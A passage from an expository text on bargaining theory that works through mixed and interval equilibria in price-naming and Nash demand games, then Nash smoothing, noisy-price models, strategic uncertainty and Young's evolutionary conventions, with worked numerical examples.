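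For any symmetric pair of prices x and 1 − x, with x below 1/2, each side concedes with probability 2x and has an expected payoff of 2x(1 − x), and the sale fails with probability (1 − 2x)². Connell and Rasmusen derive the same formulas for proportional sharing in *Splitting a Pie*. The formulas agree because the sharing rule matters here only when both sides concede, and their demands are then equal. With prices of 0.1 and 0.9, 64% of sales fail and each side's expected payoff is only 0.18.

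The prices need not be symmetric. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, the seller asks 0.1 with probability 0.8 and the buyer bids 0.4 with probability 0.4. The buyer's expected payoff is 0.72, the seller's is 0.16, and the sale fails 12% of the time. Under proportional sharing, Connell and Rasmusen's formulas give a probability of 0.93 that the seller asks 0.1 and 0.28 that the buyer bids 0.4.

### Each side's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs

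The seller's probability of 0.6 came from the buyer's gains, not hers. Strangely, a change in his preferences therefore changes her behavior and not his. Suppose the prices are again 0.3 and 0.7 and the buyer has the square-root utility from earlier sections. He now dislikes the risk of holding out, so the seller must concede more often to keep him willing to hold out, and she asks 0.3 with probability 0.81. His own probabilities stay the same because they depend on her payoffs, and her expected payoff is still 0.42.

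The share of failed sales falls from 16% to about 8%, and the buyer's average money gain rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Under the Nash solution, by contrast, his risk aversion raised the price he paid. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that, for a given set of prices, more risk-averse traders trade more often in their version of the game, in which chance picks either the bid or the ask as the price.

The seller has no reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. At equilibrium both of her asks give her 0.42, so she loses nothing by always asking 0.7. If the buyer noticed, he would bid 0.7 every time, and her gain would rise to 0.7. Because a player who mixes is indifferent between the prices used, a mixed equilibrium is never strict, whereas every common price between the valuations is a strict equilibrium.

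### Why both sides must use the same prices

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of prices that a trader might name. In the example, both traders have the support {0.3, 0.7}, and the two supports must match in equilibrium.

Suppose the seller asks 0.3 or 0.7, and the buyer bids 0.4 or 0.7. When he bids 0.4, he gets the lamp only if she asks 0.3. He would also get it then by bidding 0.3, and would pay 0.05 less, so he should replace 0.4 with 0.3. She has a reason to change too. He never bids less than 0.4, so by asking 0.4 instead of 0.3 she would sell just as often and at a higher price. If only one of them changes, their supports match, at 0.3 and 0.7 if he changes and at 0.4 and 0.7 if she does.

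A buyer should never bid strictly between two neighbouring asks, because he could lower his bid to the smaller one without losing any sales. Similarly, a seller should never ask strictly between two neighbouring bids, because she could raise her ask to the larger one without losing any sales. In the demand game, economists call two supports balanced if every demand s on one side has a matching demand of 1 − s on the other. An ask of 0.3 is a demand for 0.3, and a bid of 0.3 is a demand for 0.7, so the supports are balanced exactly when the buyer and seller use the same set of prices.

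### Adding prices in between

Suppose the traders can also name 0.5. When the buyer raises his bid from one price to the next, he pays more on every trade he would have made anyway, by k times the difference between the two prices, but he also gains the trades with sellers who ask the higher price. He is indifferent between the two bids only if the expected loss on the first group of trades equals the expected gain on the second.

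Suppose the seller asks 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. The buyer will mix over the same three prices only if each bid gives the same expected payoff. Raising the bid from 0.3 to 0.5 costs 0.1 × q₁ and gains 0.5 × q₂, so q₂ = 0.2q₁. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 costs 0.1 × (q₁ + q₂) and gains 0.3 × q₃, so q₃ = 0.4q₁. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. By symmetry, the buyer bids 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625. Each side now expects 0.4375, and 12.5% of sales fail instead of 16%.

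With five evenly spaced prices from 0.3 to 0.7, failures fall to about 10.5%, because intermediate prices let a trader hold out for a slightly better price while risking fewer sales. The improvement reaches its limit when traders may name any price in the range.

### The interval equilibrium

Let F(x) be the probability that the seller asks x or less. If the buyer raises his bid from x by a tiny amount d, he pays kd more on all the sales he would have made, at a cost of kd × F(x). He also gains sales from asks between x and x + d. The probability of such an ask is F′(x) × d, where F′ is the rate at which F increases, and each such sale is worth about 1 − x to him. He is indifferent across the whole range when

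(1 − x) × F′(x) = k × F(x).

The solution is F(x) = C/(1 − x)^k for some constant C. She never asks more than 0.7, so F(0.7) = 1, and with k = 1/2 this gives

F(x) = √(0.3 / (1 − x)).

At x = 0.3 the formula gives 0.655, so the seller asks exactly 0.3 with probability 0.655 and spreads the remaining probability over higher prices. The density F′(x) rises from 0.47 just above 0.3 to 1.67 just below 0.7. The buyer's strategy is the mirror image, with probability 0.655 on a bid of 0.7.

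The equilibrium needs this lump of probability at the most conciliatory price. A buyer who bids 0.3 gets the lamp only if the seller asks exactly 0.3. If the probability of that were zero, he would gain nothing by bidding 0.3 and would not be willing to do it, since a bid of 0.7 guarantees him a gain of at least 0.3.

There can be no second lump inside the range. If the buyer often bid exactly 0.5, the seller would not ask slightly more, since she would lose all those sales for a tiny increase in price. Her asks would then have a gap just above 0.5.

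A bid of 0.3 gives the buyer 0.7 with probability √(0.3/0.7), so his expected gain in equilibrium is √(0.3 × 0.7) = √0.21, or about 0.458. The seller's expected gain is the same, so about 8.3% of the surplus is lost. In 43% of meetings, both sides name their conciliatory price and trade at 0.5.

If the buyer could count on a price of 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half, his expected payoff would be the ordinary average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5. The interval equilibrium gives him their geometric mean, 0.458. The two-price equilibrium gives him their harmonic mean, 0.42, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/0.7 and 1/0.3.

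For other values of k and a range from a low price l to a high price h, the expected gains in the interval equilibrium are

buyer: (1 − h)^k × (1 − l)^(1 − k), seller: h^k × l^(1 − k).

Bertomeu and Cheynel print a quotient where the probabilities they derive give a product, and so conclude that the buyer would like the low end of the range to be higher. With the product, the buyer wants both ends lower and the seller wants both ends higher.

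### The demand game and proportional sharing

The interval equilibrium is simpler to derive in Nash's demand game, because each side gets only what it demands. Suppose each side demands between a and 1 − a, with a below 1/2, and let G(x) be the probability that the other side demands x or less. A demand of y succeeds with probability G(1 − y), so it gives y × G(1 − y) on average. A demand of a always succeeds and gives a. Setting the two equal and writing x for 1 − y gives

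G(x) = a / (1 − x).

Each side therefore demands exactly a with probability a/(1 − a), and its other demands have density a/(1 − x)². Connell and Rasmusen derive this density but print a/(1 − x²) in their summary. Only a/(1 − x)² makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In this game's mixed equilibria, each side's lowest demand, a, always succeeds, so its expected gain is a however many other demands it uses. With a = 0.3, each side expects 0.3 and 40% of the surplus is lost. Mixing over all the prices between 0.3 and 0.7 does not reduce this loss. The demands are then incompatible about 25% of the time, and on average another 15% of the surplus goes unclaimed.

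With proportional sharing, a side's share depends on both demands even when they are compatible, so the formula for the probabilities is no longer simple. Connell and Rasmusen write the density as an infinite series. The table compares the interval equilibria on 0.3 to 0.7 under the three rules.

| Sharing rule | Probability of the most conciliatory price | Each side's expected gain | Surplus lost |
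|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference (k = 1/2) | 0.655 | 0.458 | 8.3% |
| Proportional to demands | 0.636 | 0.445 | 11% |
| Take what you bid | 0.429 | 0.300 | 40% |

### Which supports work

In *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game*, Malueg (2010) identified balance as the key condition and proved that, under some further conditions, any balanced pair of supports has an equilibrium in which the players use all the demands in them. According to Connell and Rasmusen, this existence result covers general utility functions and a wide class of sharing rules. The main requirement is that, when the demands are compatible, a higher demand helps the side that makes it and doesn't help the other. Malueg's full description of the equilibria covers only the take-what-you-bid rule, and only equilibria in which both players expect a positive gain.

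For the price-naming game with k strictly between 0 and 1, Bertomeu and Cheynel show that, for any finite set of prices between the valuations, there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides use all of them. They also derive the interval equilibrium and others that combine an interval with infinitely many separate prices. Broman had described the equilibria with finitely many prices in 1989 and claimed that no equilibrium could combine lumps of probability with a continuous range of prices, but the interval equilibrium is a counterexample.

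Connell and Rasmusen proved the corresponding result for proportional sharing. For any interval of demands strictly between 0 and 1 for one side, and the matching interval for the other, there is exactly one interval equilibrium. In it, each side's strategy has a single lump of probability, at its lowest demand, and a density that rises at an increasing rate.

### More equilibria than before

These theorems make the selection problem worse. Suppose prices must be whole hundredths from 0.01 to 0.99. Every non-empty set of these prices is the support of exactly one equilibrium, and there are no other equilibria. The 99 sets with one price give the pure equilibria, and the other sets, about 6 × 10²⁹ of them, give the mixed equilibria. If the traders may name any price, the interval equilibria alone form a continuum, with one for each pair of endpoints.

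Connell and Rasmusen point out that traders in a mixed equilibrium can deduce the probabilities once they share an expectation about the support. But they must already expect the same set of prices, and rationality does not lead them to do so, just as it does not lead them to the shared price expectation that a pure equilibrium requires.

More sales can fail when the seller and buyer play different mixed equilibria. Suppose the seller plays her part of the two-price equilibrium on 0.3 and 0.7, while the buyer plays his part of the one on 0.4 and 0.6. She asks 0.7 with probability 0.4, and he never bids that much, so 40% of sales fail. If both had used 0.3 and 0.7, 16% would have failed, and if both had used 0.4 and 0.6, 4% would have.

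### Disagreement over the range

The next table gives the interval equilibria for several ranges, with k = 1/2.

| Range of prices | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.283 | 2.4% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.283 | 0.693 | 2.4% |

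The buyer prefers the range from 0.2 to 0.4 and the seller prefers 0.6 to 0.8, just as they would disagree over prices of 0.3 and 0.7. Moving one end of a range always helps one side and hurts the other. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that this makes it hard for the traders to agree on a range by talking beforehand, and that both can gain only if both ends move.

The traders have no conflict over symmetric ranges, since both prefer narrower ones. Both would rather play 0.4 to 0.6 than 0.3 to 0.7, for example. This preference leads them to narrow the range until only the midpoint is left, which is a pure equilibrium. Anyone who accepts symmetry and mutual benefit as guides should therefore recommend a price of 0.5, with no randomising.

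For every mixed equilibrium there are also definite prices that both sides would prefer. On the range from 0.3 to 0.7, any definite price between 0.459 and 0.541 gives each side more than 0.458. On the range from 0.2 to 0.4, both sides do better with a definite price of 0.29 or 0.30.

A chance to try again need not reduce the waste. Bertomeu and Cheynel consider traders who discount later gains and meet a new partner after a failed sale. Suppose the prices are 0.3 and 0.7 and a gain at the next meeting is worth half as much as one now. Traders then lose less when both hold out, so each side concedes 36% of the time instead of 60%. About 41% of meetings end without a sale, and each side's expected gain, including gains from later meetings, falls from 0.42 to 0.37.

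### What a mixture can mean

Few people choose a price by rolling a die, and a trader who did would have no reason to prefer the equilibrium probabilities to any others. Crawford, in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, describes a reading that avoids both difficulties, in which the seller's mixed strategy represents the buyer's beliefs about her ask. She may know that she will ask 0.7 while he thinks there is a 60% chance that she will ask 0.3.

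John Harsanyi proposed another reading in 1973, in which the mixture describes differences among people. Suppose every trader has a private taste for or against holding out, worth between −0.01 and 0.01, with every value equally likely. With the prices 0.3 and 0.7, each trader then has a definite best choice. A buyer whose taste for holding out is worth more than about 0.002 bids 0.3, and all other buyers bid 0.7. In equilibrium, 59.6% of traders on each side concede. If tastes range from −0.05 to 0.05, the figure is 58.3%, and as the range shrinks to zero, it approaches 60%.

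Nobody in this population randomises, but a trader who meets a stranger from it faces the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium. *Purification* (Morris, 2008) reviews Harsanyi's proof that, in almost all games, every equilibrium can be reproduced this way. Bertomeu and Cheynel adopt this reading for the price-naming game, which they apply to short-term dealings in which the traders have had no chance to settle on a price. This reading explains why a trader's choice might look random, but not which prices the population uses. Other populations could have 80% of sellers asking 0.4 and 20% asking 0.6, or every seller asking 0.5. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* finds that whether a population would stay near a mixed equilibrium as its members adjust can depend on how their tastes vary.

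Different valuations cannot always play the role of these private tastes. Suppose sellers choose among several prices with the equilibrium probabilities, so that a buyer who values the lamp at exactly 1 is indifferent between bidding any of them. A buyer who values it slightly more strictly prefers the highest bid, because getting the lamp matters more to that buyer, and one who values it slightly less strictly prefers the lowest. Only buyers who value it at exactly 1 are willing to bid a price in between, and if they all bid the same one, the population uses at most three bids.

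Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that a mixture over four or more prices cannot come from private valuations alone if each valuation leads to only one price. They propose using this to distinguish coordination failures from failures caused by private information. But the test relies on exact frequencies, which real bids would only approximate.

### Breakdown between informed bargainers

The best argument for mixed equilibria is that they predict some failed deals even when both sides know everything relevant. The Nash solution and Rubinstein's alternating-offers model both predict certain agreement in that case. The no-trade equilibrium also allows for failure, but it requires both sides to demand the whole surplus, which people who fail to agree in experiments don't usually do.

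In experiments around 1980, Alvin Roth and colleagues asked pairs of people to divide 100 lottery tickets by exchanging messages and proposals before a deadline. Each person's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. Both knew how many tickets there were and that the other wanted as many as possible. According to Crawford's lectures on bargaining, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. Failures were most common when people knew enough to appeal to more than one standard of fairness, or when they were unsure what the other person knew.

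Roth (1985), in *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining*, proposed that such pairs were playing a mixed equilibrium over the divisions that seemed fair. With prizes of $5 and $20, one candidate is an equal split of the tickets. Another gives 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize and 20 to the other, so that both have the same expected winnings.

In the demand game with only these two divisions, the person with the $5 prize holds out for 80 tickets with probability 0.6 and the other holds out for 50 with probability 0.375, so they fail to agree 22.5% of the time. If compatible demands instead split any unclaimed tickets equally, the failure rate is about 10%. Both rates lie within the observed range of 8% to 33%, but that range is too wide to test the theory closely. Crawford reports that the predicted failure rates were close to those in the original experiments, but that in a larger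 1988 experiment by Roth and others, the model did not fully explain how the rate changes with the conditions.

Even where the model fits, the two divisions come from the subjects' ideas about fairness. The demand game has a mixed equilibrium for 50-50 and 80-20, but it also has one for 63-37 and 71-29.

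## Selection by small errors and uncertainty

Every common price is an equilibrium of the price-naming game because a seller who asks slightly more than the bid loses the whole sale. Nash got a single solution to the demand game by making the chance of agreement fall gradually as demands rise, instead of dropping straight to zero. Later economists looked for more natural reasons for a gradual fall, such as errors in transmitting prices or uncertainty about what the other side will do. Most of their models select the Nash solution, but only if the errors or uncertainty affect both sides in the same way.

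### Nash's smoothed demand game

Suppose the seller demands x and the buyer demands y out of a surplus of 1. In Nash's smoothed version of the game, the probability of agreement, h, is 1 when x + y is at most 1 and falls smoothly towards 0 as x + y rises above 1.

A risk-neutral seller gains x × h on average, and a risk-neutral buyer gains y × h. Asking for more increases what a side gets from an agreement but makes an agreement less likely. Let r be the proportional rate at which the chance falls, so that when r = 2, an extra 0.01 of demand cuts the chance by about 2%. The same extra 0.01 raises the seller's gain from an agreement by a fraction 0.01/x. She has no reason to change her demand when the two effects balance, and the same is true of the buyer. Their first-order conditions are therefore

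1/x = r and 1/y = r.

If the chance depends only on the total demand, r is the same for both sides, so x must equal y.

Unequal demands are unstable. Suppose the seller demands about 0.7 and the buyer about 0.3, and r is 2. Demanding an extra 0.01 would raise the buyer's gain from an agreement by 3.3% and cut the chance of agreement by only 2%, so he asks for more. The same increase would raise the seller's gain by 1.4% and cut the chance by 2%, so she does better by asking for less.

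*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) uses an explicit formula for the chance that two demands, x and y, are still met when they add up to more than the surplus. When the surplus is a fixed sum of money, scaled to 1, this chance is h = exp(−(x + y − 1)²/ε), which falls faster as the total rises if ε is smaller. With ε = 0.1, each side demands 0.546 and they agree 92% of the time. With ε = 0.01, each demands 0.505 and they agree 99% of the time. As ε shrinks to zero, the demands approach 1/2 and the chance of disagreement approaches zero.

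If the buyer has the square-root utility from earlier sections, adding 1% to his money adds only about 0.5% to his utility, so his condition becomes 1/(2y) = r. The seller's condition is still 1/x = r. Together these conditions give x = 2y, and since the total approaches 1, the price approaches 2/3, which is the Nash price for these two traders.

The Nash solution survives for a more general reason. With x and y now measured in utility, the x that maximizes x × y × h for a fixed y also maximizes x × h, because y is then a constant factor. The same is true for y when x is fixed. The pair that maximizes the product is therefore an equilibrium of the smoothed game.

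The Nash solution is a compatible pair, so its chance of agreement, h, is 1. The pair with the largest x × y × h must therefore have an x × y at least as large as the Nash solution's. As the blur narrows, that pair must also lie closer and closer to the compatible pairs, since h is nearly zero elsewhere. Only pairs close to the Nash solution meet both requirements.

### What a rigorous version requires

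Nash's argument was informal. Formal versions came from Ken Binmore in 1987 and from Eric van Damme in a book that first appeared in the same year and had a second edition in 1991. Van Damme's version, as Duman and Trockel set it out, requires the following of the chance h:

- It is continuous and always positive, and it equals 1 for every compatible pair of demands.
- When a pair of demands is further than ε from being compatible, both h and x × y × h are below ε.

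The condition on x × y × h rules out smoothings in which enormous demands keep a small chance of success. Without it, the demands that maximize the product might be far from any feasible division.

Van Damme then counts an equilibrium of the original game as stable if every sequence of such smoothings, with ε shrinking to zero, has equilibria that approach it. The Nash solution is stable by the product argument above. No other equilibrium is stable, because with the exponential formula the smoothed game has only one equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution.

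The theorem promises an equilibrium near the Nash solution for every allowed smoothing, but a particular smoothing may have other equilibria too. Suppose the traders are unsure of the surplus and think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.1. The chance of agreement is then 1 up to a total demand of 1 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.1. (A negligible positive chance beyond 1.1 would bring this within van Damme's conditions.)

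Demands of 0.7 and 0.3 are still an equilibrium. A seller who asks for 0.71 succeeds only 90% of the time and gains 0.639 on average, less than 0.7. A buyer who asks for 0.31 gains 0.279 on average, less than 0.3. The same holds for every division that gives each side at least 0.1, and if the range of possible surpluses narrows, even more divisions are equilibria. This smoothing doesn't select a single division because the chance of success starts to fall at its full rate as soon as the total passes 1. In the exponential formula the chance falls very gradually at first, so both sides raise their demands until the total is slightly above 1, where their incentives differ.

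R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised a different objection in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. They accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote, as quoted by Duman and Trockel, "we fail to see why it is relevant". The story of two people making demands doesn't explain why incompatible demands should sometimes succeed. According to Van Essen, the complaint was that Nash tailored the smoothing to the structure of his game. Nash had argued in defence that his class of smoothing methods was broader than it first seemed, because many other methods are equivalent to it. But the straight-line example shows that the class must still exclude some plausible kinds of uncertainty to give a unique answer.

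### Prices that arrive with errors

A more natural source of smoothness is that the traders' prices may be reported with errors. In Van Essen's model, an intermediary misreports the prices. This could be the software of an online market, with rounding rules and bugs that the traders don't know in detail. The errors are independent, and every error between −z and z is equally likely. The lamp sells if the reported bid is at least the reported ask. The buyer then pays the reported bid and the seller receives the reported ask.

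Suppose the lamp is again worth 100 to the buyer and 0 to the seller. If the seller raises her ask by a small amount d, she receives d more from every sale that still goes through. If P is the chance of a sale, this is worth d × P on average. But she loses the sales in which the reported bid only just covered the reported ask. Let d × M be the chance of losing a sale in this way, and let m be the average price in these marginal sales. Her best ask balances the two effects:

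P = M × m.

If the buyer lowers his bid by d, he saves d on every remaining sale and loses the same marginal sales, which are worth 100 − m to him on average. His best bid therefore satisfies

P = M × (100 − m).

Both conditions can hold only if m = 50. In a marginal sale, the reported ask and the reported bid are equal, and each is within z of the price that trader named. Both named prices must therefore be within z of 50, and they converge to 50 as the errors shrink. The same reasoning holds for bounded errors with any smooth enough distribution, not only when all errors are equally likely, and the seller's and buyer's distributions can differ.

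When errors are equally likely, Van Essen's conditions determine the exact prices. The bid and the ask, a, add up to 100, and the bid exceeds the ask by 2z(a − z)/(a + z).

| Largest error, z | Seller asks | Buyer bids | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 0.08% |

Each trader concedes a little as insurance against a bad report, and the insurance becomes unnecessary as the errors disappear.

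Van Essen also proves that the game has only one equilibrium in which trade is possible. Without errors, the seller's best reply to a bid of 70 is an ask of 70, and neither trader then gains by changing price. With errors, each trader's best reply changes by less than the other's price does, so the two reply curves can cross only once. For example, if z = 10 and the buyer bids 70, the seller's best ask is 56.1. The buyer's best reply to that is 66.8, the seller's best reply to that is 53.1, and further replies lead to a bid of 56.3 and an ask of 43.7.

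When the maximum error z is at least half the surplus, neither trader's price depends on the other's. The seller asks z and the buyer bids 100 − z, the lowest ask and highest bid that rule out trading at a loss. With z = 60, she asks 60 and he bids 40, and the lamp sells only when the errors make the reported bid at least as high as the reported ask, which happens about 35% of the time.

The no-trade equilibria survive these errors, so Van Essen's model selects a price only for traders who already expect that a sale is possible. These equilibria survive only because the errors are limited in size. In 1987, Binmore sketched a version in which errors can be of any size, so no pair of prices rules out a sale. According to Van Essen, Binmore's analysis suggested that all the equilibria would then approach the Nash solution, unless the error distributions were pathological.

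### The dispute over Carlsson's model

In 1991, Hans Carlsson had published a more general model with bounded errors. Its traders may be risk-averse, the errors can follow many distributions, and the price is a weighted average of the two reported prices. Carlsson concluded that an equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the errors vanish.

Van Essen argues that the payoff functions behind this conclusion are wrong. When errors are bounded, trade may be certain, impossible, or dependent on how the ranges of the two reported prices overlap. Van Essen derives different formulas for these cases and objects that Carlsson used a single one. The limits of the ranges also move when a trader changes price, and Van Essen says Carlsson left this out when calculating the effect of such a change. Carlsson used these expressions throughout the analysis, so Van Essen recommends treating all its claims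 with skepticism. The criticism does not apply to Binmore's version, because unbounded errors have no limits that could move.

The criticism of Carlsson's payoff formula seems too strong. The formula, as Van Essen reproduces it, adds up the payoffs over all reported prices, and it is always correct if impossible errors have a probability density of zero. The criticism of Carlsson's expression for the effect of a price change matters more. That expression is correct if the density of errors falls continuously to zero at the limits, but not if it drops suddenly, as it does when all possible errors are equally likely. In that case, the expression would imply that changing a price has no effect on the seller's payoff.

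Van Essen's own proof avoids the problem, but it covers only risk-neutral traders, equally likely errors and the rule that each side trades at its own reported price.

### Doubt about the other side's choice

In Van Essen's equilibrium, each trader correctly predicts the price the other will name and is unsure only about how it will be reported. Real traders are more likely to be unsure which price the other will name. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) studies the demand game under this kind of uncertainty. Nobody makes an error, and each side assigns some probability to a range of demands by the other.

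Each trader believes that the other's demand is the actual demand plus t times a random term, where t measures the amount of doubt. Each chooses the best demand given this belief. A pair of demands is robust to strategic uncertainty if there are distributions of the random terms, one for each trader, for which the chosen demands approach that pair as t shrinks to zero. It is strictly robust if this happens for every distribution in a broad class that includes the normal distribution.

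The first-order conditions look like those of Nash's smoothed game, except that each side has its own estimate of the risk. The seller's demand satisfies 1/x = r with her value of r, and the buyer's satisfies 1/y = r with his. If the doubts have the same distribution, the two values of r are equal at any pair of demands, so the traders get equal shares. For example, if each side's doubt is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, each demands 0.488, and together they leave 0.024 unclaimed as a safety margin.

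Suppose the buyer's standard deviation is 0.03, while the seller's is still 0.01. She then demands 0.88 and he demands 0.09. At any given margin, asking for a little more looks riskier to him than to her, because he can't predict her as well. So he demands less, and since she can predict him closely, she claims most of what he gives up. If both standard deviations shrink to zero while his stays three times as large as hers, her share approaches the whole surplus.

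The split can be unequal even when both sides' doubts have the same spread. Suppose they both follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, with a scale of 0.01, but the buyer's is shifted up by 0.0085, so that he thinks the seller is slightly more likely to demand too much. The seller then demands 0.67 and the buyer 0.29, a ratio of 7 to 3. The ratio stays at 7 to 3 as the scale and the shift both shrink to zero. Without the shift, which is less than a hundredth of the surplus, the two would split the surplus equally.

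Andersson and colleagues prove, by choosing a suitable shift, that every division of the whole surplus is robust to some pair of doubts, but none is strictly robust. The test is much more decisive in other games, such as one they study in which firms with rising costs compete by naming prices. That game also has a continuum of equilibria, but the test selects the same single price whatever the doubts, and that price fits what subjects tended to choose in experiments.

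Argenton, Andersson and Weibull later published the bargaining result separately, in *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in the Nash demand game* (2018). They report that symmetric doubt selects the Nash solution and asymmetric doubt selects a weighted one, with the larger share going to the less uncertain side. In the 2010 version, they contrast this result, which depends on the distributions, with Carlsson's, which doesn't. The results differ because in the error model, where an intermediary garbles the prices, a greedier buyer and a greedier seller put the same marginal sales at risk, and both know it. With private doubts, each side has its own idea of which sales are at risk.

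Andersson and colleagues ask only what would happen if the players had slight doubts, whatever the reason. They say they aren't telling players what to believe. The result therefore predicts an equal split only if we have some reason to think the two sides are equally unsure of each other, for example because they have had similar experience with similar opponents.

### Noisy choices and bargaining toughness

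Another approach puts the noise in the choice of demand and makes mistakes that lose more utility rarer. In a logit equilibrium, each side chooses a demand at random, with a probability proportional to exp(u/μ), where u is the average utility the demand would bring and μ measures how error-prone the side is. Each side's beliefs about the other must match the other's actual probabilities. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2001) proves that the demand game always has such an equilibrium, but proves that it is unique only for very error-prone players. When risk-neutral players divide a surplus of 1, the uniqueness proof requires μ above 3.84, while estimates from other experiments suggest a realistic value of about 0.1. At μ = 0.1, the computed demands average only 0.431, because a player loses more by asking for too much than by leaving something unclaimed. Each side gains 0.316 on average,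 which rises to 0.436 at μ = 0.05. The computations found only one equilibrium in every case. They are consistent with convergence to the Nash solution as μ shrinks, but don't prove it. In one case, the first player's utility from a share x is √(1 + 20x) − 1 and the second player is risk-neutral. The Nash solution gives the first player 0.4, and that player's average demand was 0.389 at μ = 0.05. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 0.42, not the 0.126 printed in the paper, so the example doesn't clearly distinguish the two solutions.

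Rasmusen replaces demands with a choice of how tough to be. Each side's share is its toughness divided by the total toughness, and the chance that bargaining breaks down is the total divided by 12. The seller's average gain is then x/(x + y) − x/12, where x is her toughness and y is the buyer's. The only equilibrium has both sides choosing a toughness of 3, which gives an equal split but a 50% chance of breakdown. Rasmusen shows that the breakdown rate can be lower. If the chance of breakdown is instead (x + y)ⁿ/(12n), it is 1/(n + 1) in equilibrium, and the split stays equal. The split is equal because a side with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and therefore less reason to be tough. A more risk-averse side gets less than half, because here it faces a real risk of losing the deal. The model is simple because it assumes, without explaining why, that toughness wins a larger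 share.

### Why equal risks lead to an equal split

A side in these models usually raises its demand until the proportional gain from asking for more equals the proportional increase in the risk it sees. The original game has no such balance, because asking for more takes the risk of failure from zero to certainty. Any smooth risk creates a balance, and the division then depends on how the two sides' risks compare. Reducing the noise brings the demands closer to dividing the whole surplus, but it doesn't make the risks more equal.

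Duman and Trockel use this to argue that the symmetric Nash solution is no more stable than the weighted ones. They keep van Damme's approach but let the same smoothing affect the two sides differently. The seller's demand is multiplied by h raised to the power 1/(2α), and the buyer's by h raised to 1/(2(1 − α)), where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α = 2/3, the powers are 0.75 and 1.5. When h is 0.9, the seller's average gain is 92% of her demand and the buyer's is 85% of his. He sees the risk rise twice as fast as she does, so he stops raising his demand at half of hers, and the division approaches 2/3 for her and 1/3 for him.

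When α = 1/2, both powers are 1, which gives van Damme's result. Every division that gives both sides something is stable for exactly one value of α. Duman and Trockel conclude that the smoothing led to the equal split only because earlier authors had built symmetry into it.

The mathematics is correct, but the unequal powers need an explanation. A deal goes through for both traders or for neither, so it can't have a 92% chance for one and an 85% chance for the other. The traders could disagree about the chance, as they do when one is less sure of the other, or one side's greed could raise the chance of breakdown more than the other's. In Rasmusen's example of the second case, an extra unit of toughness from the weaker side adds four times as much to the exponent that determines the chance of breakdown as one from the stronger side, and the stronger side gets 80%.

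If neither explanation applies, both sides face the same known risk of losing the deal, and the symmetric solution follows without assuming anything more about fairness. This is a good argument for the equal split when the noise comes from a market's software, because both traders can learn how often it makes mistakes. It is weaker when the noise is each trader's doubt about the other, because the rules of the game don't make those doubts equal.

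## Selection by precedent and rare mistakes

Traders usually have some idea of the prices others have agreed on, and this shapes what they expect from each other. Peyton Young based a theory of bargaining on such precedents in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). In his model, each trader looks at some past deals and names the price that would have done best in them, but occasionally a trader names an odd price for no reason. Over a very long time, one price is used far more often than any other, and it is close to the Nash solution if buyers and sellers look at the same number of deals.

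The traders don't need to know each other's utilities or work out an equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya, 1994) contrasts this with the error models of Binmore and Carlsson, which assume the traders are already playing an equilibrium.

### The model

Young used Nash's demand game, so the buyer pays his bid and the seller receives only her ask. All prices are multiples of a smallest money unit, δ, and run from δ to 1 − δ. There is a large population of sellers and another of buyers, and everyone can consult a record of the last m meetings. Each meeting works as follows:

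1. Chance picks one seller and one buyer.
2. The seller draws n meetings at random from the record and looks at the bids. The buyer draws his own n meetings and looks at the asks.
3. Each treats the sample as a forecast and names the price with the highest average utility against it. If several prices tie, any of them may be chosen.
4. With a small probability ε, a trader ignores the sample and names a random price instead.
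5. The new bid and ask enter the record, whether or not there was a sale, and the oldest meeting drops out.

Suppose a risk-neutral seller samples 100 past meetings and finds 60 bids of 0.5 and 40 of 0.6. An ask of 0.5 would have sold every time, for an average of 0.5, while an ask of 0.6 would have averaged 0.24, so she asks 0.5. If 90 of the bids had been 0.6, an ask of 0.6 would have averaged 0.54, and she would have asked 0.6.

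Young calls this behaviour adaptive play. It resembles fictitious play, an older learning model in which players respond to the whole history of the game. In adaptive play, they see only part of the recent record, and two sellers may see different parts.

### How a convention forms

Suppose first that nobody makes mistakes, and that both sides named 0.3 in all m remembered meetings. Every possible sample then contains only 0.3, so 0.3 is the best reply for both the seller and the buyer. The new meeting is identical to the one that drops out, so the record never changes. Young calls such a state a convention.

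The same is true of 0.97 or any other price that the money unit allows. Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, also gives the converse. A record that never changes must repeat one bid and one ask, and these must be the same price because the best reply to a constant bid is an ask equal to it. The conventions are therefore exactly the strict equilibria.

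The no-trade equilibrium is not a convention, even if the rules allow a bid of 0 and an ask of 1. A buyer who has only ever seen asks of 1 expects to gain nothing from any bid, so he is indifferent among his bids and will sometimes bid more than 0. This is an advantage over error models like Van Essen's, in which the no-trade equilibria survive.

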